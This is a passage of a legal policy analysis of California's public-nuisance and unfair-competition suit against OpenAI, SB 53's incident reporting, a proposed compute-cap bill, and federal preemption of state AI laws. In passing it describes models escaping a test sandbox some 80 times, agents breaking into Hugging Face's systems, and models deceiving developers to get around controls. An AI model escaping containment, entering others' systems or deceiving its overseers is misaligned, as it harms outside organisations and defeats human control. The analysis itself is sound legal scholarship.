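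The same timeline also supports acting earlier. Bonta's investigation began after the attack, and neither the UCL nor nuisance law required OpenAI to tell the state about earlier escapes. His office says OpenAI then answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. That is hard to reconcile with Pusateri's account of a constructive relationship. The state can ask a court to enforce its subpoenas and can demand evidence through discovery in the lawsuit, but both take time, and OpenAI can keep testing in the meantime.

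The deception claim also gives developers an odd incentive to keep quiet about testing. It depends on OpenAI having made promises about its tests, so a developer that made none would be harder to sue.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fixes this. It makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and penalizes them for not following it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the statute as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies, and says California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

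Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk." The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The statute's list of relevant conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but the known damage from the Hugging Face attack seems far below that threshold. Developers must also report models that deceive them to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. That might cover some of OpenAI's incidents, but it would be difficult to argue within the 15-day reporting deadline.

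SB 53 leaves injured people's legal rights unchanged. Senator Scott Wiener, its author, said in 2025 that it would impose no new liability for harms caused by AI. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of liability provisions to industry lobbying. OpenAI might argue in its defense that the legislature considered frontier AI and chose disclosure over liability. But declining to create new liability does not abolish existing liability. The legislature expressly displaced new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and could have displaced the UCL and nuisance law in the same way. The findings in *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) also state that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care," which suggests that the legislature intended ordinary duties to survive.

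### Penalties compared

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can seek them. That maximum equals the penalties for 400 UCL violations at $2,500 each. The table applies both maximums to the 80 losses of control and to a hypothetical one million Californians who saw a misleading safety claim.

| Law | What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
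|---|---|---|---|
| UCL | Losses of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| UCL | People who saw a misleading claim | 1 million | $2.5 billion |
| SB 53 | A failure to follow the published framework | 1 | $1 million |
| SB 53 | Unreported incidents, if all 80 had to be reported | 80 | $80 million |

A $200,000 penalty would be negligible for OpenAI. UCL penalties would deter the company only if the judge counted violations by the number of people misled, and judges can reduce a total that seems excessive. The possible penalty for each failure is much easier to predict under SB 53, but that law covers fewer failures.

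### Do developers have fair notice?

Critics of broad laws can reasonably object that an engineer can't work out how to build a sandbox from words such as "unfair" and "unreasonable." Bonta's general advisory mentioned public nuisance 22 months before the suit, but its examples covered AI products and decisions and gave no guidance on containing a model during testing.

The objection is weakest against the deception claim, because OpenAI chose its own words. Bonta's office also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company that has described a danger and its own precautions can't easily claim surprise when the state holds it to that description. Nuisance law also offers some protection, since the lead paint companies were liable for promoting a use they knew was hazardous. The objection is much stronger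 against an unfairness claim, because courts haven't settled on a test for unfairness.

More detailed rules would give better notice, but legislators have to guess what will go wrong, and a broad law is useful for the cases they miss. SB 53's drafters, for example, considered loss of control and still wrote a definition that may exclude the Hugging Face attack.

The legislature has considered an answer to the notice problem that is more generous to developers. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes a 2025 bill that would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by AI models certified by a private body designated by the Attorney General. The bill would have made developers' liability clearer, but people harmed by a certified model would have lost much of the protection of existing law.

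### The Keeping Human Control of AI Act

Bonta's latest move suggests that he doesn't think lawsuits are enough. He and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Becker's announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, is dated December 4, 2026, but according to press reports he introduced the bill on December 7, the first day of the new session.

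The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require leading developers to publish monthly figures on how much computing power they use for safety and for advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would check the figures. The bill would also cap the share of computing power used for recursive self-improvement and make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, without naming them, and that the cost of the evaluations was still undecided.

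It is less clear when the limits would apply. The San Francisco Focal's first report describes a cap that the state adjusts. Its second, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes powers that the Office of Emergency Services could use only after certain findings, such as that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. A standing cap would restrict every covered lab from the start. Powers that require findings would depend on officials recognizing the danger in time, and the monthly reports could help them do that.

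Bonta said he supports the bill as a way to address the issues behind the OpenAI suit, but the two are less closely connected than that suggests. He accuses OpenAI of running dangerous tests in a leaky sandbox with poor monitoring, and a lab could do all of that while staying under a computing cap. A companion package from Senator Jerry McNerney seems to address the problem more directly. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the lawmakers' proposals include safety standards, stronger human oversight, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

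## Would federal preemption leave existing state law in force?

Federal preemption would probably leave most existing state law in force. The most detailed federal proposals to override state AI laws have exempted generally applicable laws, the kind Bonta's advisories mainly rely on. But the proposals word the exemption differently, and the wording determines how much of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) would remain in force.

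### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Preemption is express when Congress states in a statute that it is overriding state law, and implied when courts infer it. Courts infer preemption if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left states no room, if a company couldn't obey both laws, or if the state law would obstruct Congress's goals. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, so courts have little basis for inferring preemption.

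Express preemption can displace general laws too. In the late 1980s, state attorneys general published guidelines on how their existing consumer protection laws applied to airline advertising. Like Bonta, they said they were not creating new law. The US Supreme Court held in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that states couldn't enforce those laws against fare advertisements, because Congress had barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. The Court rejected the argument that the phrase covered only laws aimed at airlines. A general law therefore survives express preemption only if Congress words the provision narrowly or includes an exemption.

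Federal law already limits what California can do about AI. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the creator of an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement challenged two 2024 California statutes on election deepfakes. AB 2655 covered large platforms, and AB 2839 restricted people from distributing deceptive content near an election. A federal judge struck down both in August 2025. The judge found that AB 2655 conflicted with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. AB 2839 was struck down under the First Amendment, not because a federal statute preempted it.

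Section 230 and the First Amendment limit general state laws as well as AI-specific ones. Section 230 overrides any inconsistent state law, so Bonta couldn't avoid the AB 2655 ruling by suing platforms over the same posts under the UCL. It gives much less protection to a developer whose own model produced the harmful content, and it wouldn't protect OpenAI from claims about hacking by its agents or its own safety promises. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

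### The 2025 moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI for ten years. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the text. The bill would still have let states impose requirements under a generally applicable law if they treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions.

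IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concluded that technology-neutral laws on civil rights and consumer protection might escape the moratorium. IAPP also reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, rejected the claim that it would stop states from using consumer protection law against AI fraud.

The text didn't clearly achieve this. The exemption for general laws was part of a list of conditions joined by "and," and the first condition required a law's main purpose and effect to be removing obstacles to AI or streamlining its adoption. Read literally, the text exempted a general law only if it promoted AI, which is not the UCL's purpose. The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend this reading, but a company facing a UCL suit could have argued for it. California's best reply would have been that the UCL needed no exemption because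 it doesn't regulate AI.

A separate exception preserved any provision to the extent that violating it "carries a criminal penalty." Breaking California's False Advertising Law is a misdemeanor, while a UCL violation is not in itself a crime. A vendor that falsely advertised its tenant-screening model as unbiased would therefore have been easier to sue under the False Advertising Law than under the UCL. The Senate Commerce Committee's version removed this exception, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2025).

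The committee also turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband subsidies, probably because Senate rules restrict non-budgetary provisions in budget bills.

In late June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a compromise that shortened the pause to five years and listed examples of exempt laws, such as those on child sexual abuse material. Even general laws would lose their exemption if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, predicted extensive litigation over that phrase and thought some data protection laws might fail the test. The California Consumer Privacy Act would have been an obvious law to challenge, because training a model can require far more personal data than running an ordinary business. A coalition of more than 130 organizations, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are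 Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, objected that states would have to prove their laws imposed no such burden.

The deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, said Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

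*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) argues that the moratorium strained constitutional limits because it would have blocked state laws whether or not they conflicted with federal policy. This objection seems weaker than the political one. Congress can't order states not to legislate, but it can give companies a right to be free of state regulation, as it did for airlines.

### The December 2025 executive order

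President Trump also pursued preemption through an executive order on December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order can't displace state law without authority from the Constitution or Congress, and Congress has not given the President a general power to cancel state AI laws.

Trump instead told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and make the states that have them ineligible for some broadband money, as far as federal law allows. He told other agencies to consider similar conditions on discretionary grants. He also asked his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state AI laws.

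The order does not exempt generally applicable laws, but it targets "State AI laws," a term it does not define. The planned legislation was to leave in force otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own use of AI. The list does not include consumer protection or civil rights.

One ground for the task force's lawsuits is that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument could be hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

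Another part of the order bears more directly on the advisories. Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the ban on deception in its governing statute preempts state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs." His example was a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The same theory could be used against older laws, because a landlord who adjusts a tenant-screening model to comply with FEHA's ban on housing discrimination also changes its outputs. But a recommendation to reject an applicant isn't a statement of fact, so changing the recommendation doesn't make it false. An FTC policy statement, like Bonta's advisories, wouldn't bind courts, and the FTC's statute has long coexisted with state consumer protection laws.

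The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had joined the 2023 statement on automated systems, meanwhile took down its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. That April, Trump told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. California's bans on disparate impact, in FEHA and section 11135, don't depend on federal guidance, and the UCL can still borrow federal statutes that remain in force. But a company with a skewed hiring model is now less likely to face a federal investigation, so enforcement depends more on states and private plaintiffs.

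### The bills and drafts of 2026

By mid-2026, Obernolte was working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have imposed transparency and auditing rules on leading developers and, for three years, blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft exempted general laws, as well as rules on what happens after a model is deployed.

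They followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), the act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. PRIA, a service that summarizes bills automatically, lists the blocked subjects as risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Jay Obernolte's office said the uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

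| Proposal | State laws it would block | Treatment of general laws |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Laws regulating AI, for 10 years | Exempt if they treat AI like comparable systems, but the drafting left this in doubt |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Broadly the same laws, for 5 years | Exempt unless they burden AI unduly or disproportionately |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 draft | Laws specifically regulating model development, for 3 years | Exempt |
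| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk | Exempt if they don't target developers |

Two later drafts also included preemption. Stan reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A draft that the AI developer Anthropic circulated in Congress would have overridden some state laws. After the draft leaked, the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

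Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), however, reports that none of the three recent major proposals it examined, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. None of the three has become law.

State AI statutes can also face constitutional challenges unrelated to preemption. In December 2025, xAI sued Bonta over AB 2013, the training data law, arguing among other things that the law would expose trade secrets and compel speech.

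### Does exempting general laws leave a gap?

Supporters of preemption can cite Bonta's advisories to argue that blocking AI-specific statutes shouldn't leave people unprotected, because existing law already covers AI. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* made a version of this argument in 2025, listing unfair and deceptive practices law, civil rights law and common law remedies among the protections that would remain.

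Bonta and 39 other attorneys general nevertheless opposed the moratorium in a letter to Congress in May 2025. They argued that it would eliminate reasonable state responses to known harms, such as deepfakes, without replacing them with federal rules, and that states can respond to new technology faster than Congress. The group was bipartisan, and the legal blog Inside Privacy reports that 17 Republican governors also opposed the moratorium. That November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress urging it not to revive the idea.

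Bonta's position is consistent because he treats existing law as a minimum. R Street's argument works well for deception but badly for duties that no general law imposes, such as SB 53's requirement to report critical safety incidents.

Experts also agree very little on what "generally applicable" means for AI, according to *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, 2025). Bullock thought a court would probably not consider SB 53 generally applicable, because it imposes duties specifically on AI companies. SB 1120, California's law on insurers' use of AI, is harder to classify because it names AI but also covers algorithms and "other software tools." An insurer using a simple scoring formula therefore has the same duties as one using a language model, which might have counted as equal treatment under the House moratorium. The Great American AI Act draft would probably not have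 preempted SB 1120, because the law regulates how insurers use software rather than how developers build it.

Preemption would also stop states from passing new laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that this is a bigger objection to the Great American AI Act than the loss of current statutes, because risks will grow as models improve. For example, the computing cap in Senator Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would directly regulate how companies develop models, so the federal draft would almost certainly have blocked it. Bonta couldn't impose a similar cap through the UCL unless he first proved that a company had broken existing law.

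### A UCL claim that borrows a blocked statute

Suppose Congress blocked AB 2013, and Bonta then used the UCL to sue a developer that had published no summary of its training data. The UCL is a general law, but the developer's only offense would be breaching AB 2013, so a win for Bonta would in effect enforce the blocked statute.

Courts would be unlikely to let a state avoid preemption this way. Bullock points to *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. Federal law didn't allow the state to regulate slaughterhouses, but California argued that a sales ban was different. The Supreme Court held that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Otherwise, any state could have avoided preemption by regulating sales instead.

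Bonta would still have some options. If the developer had voluntarily published a false summary, the deception would violate the UCL even without AB 2013. He might also be able to base a UCL claim on a new federal law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers bring a UCL claim based on federal bank disclosure rules, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under the federal statute. If Congress replaced SB 53 with similar federal duties, breaching those duties could violate the UCL unless Congress ruled that out. The Great American AI Act draft would have expressly let state attorneys general seek injunctions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A developer could argue that this provision shows Congress didn't want states to add their own penalties.

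### An injunction that dictates how a lab tests its models

The suit against OpenAI is a harder case. The UCL and public nuisance law apply to every kind of business, so a federal exemption for general laws should protect the suit and any penalties for misleading statements. The injunction is more vulnerable, because a judge might have to specify how OpenAI isolates and monitors experimental models.

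Under the Great American AI Act draft, "development" includes training a model and evaluating it before deployment. OpenAI could argue that a detailed order about its sandboxes regulates development, and that *National Meat* requires courts to look at what a state measure does rather than what it is called. California could answer that the draft blocks laws that specifically regulate development, and that neither of its laws does. On the draft's wording, California has the better argument. That argument would be even stronger under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, if PRIA's summary is right, because containment isn't one of the three blocked subjects. An order requiring outside audits or incident reports would be riskier.

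Even an express exemption might not protect every claim under existing state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that Honda should have installed an airbag in her car. Federal safety law preserved common law liability, but the Supreme Court blocked her suit because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. If a federal agency gave developers a similar choice of containment methods, a California judge probably couldn't order OpenAI to use a particular one.

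A judge could reduce this risk by ordering a result instead of a method. For example, the judge could forbid OpenAI from letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission, and leave the design of the sandbox to the company. That would look much less like a state safety standard for AI development, but it would give OpenAI's engineers less guidance on what they have to do.
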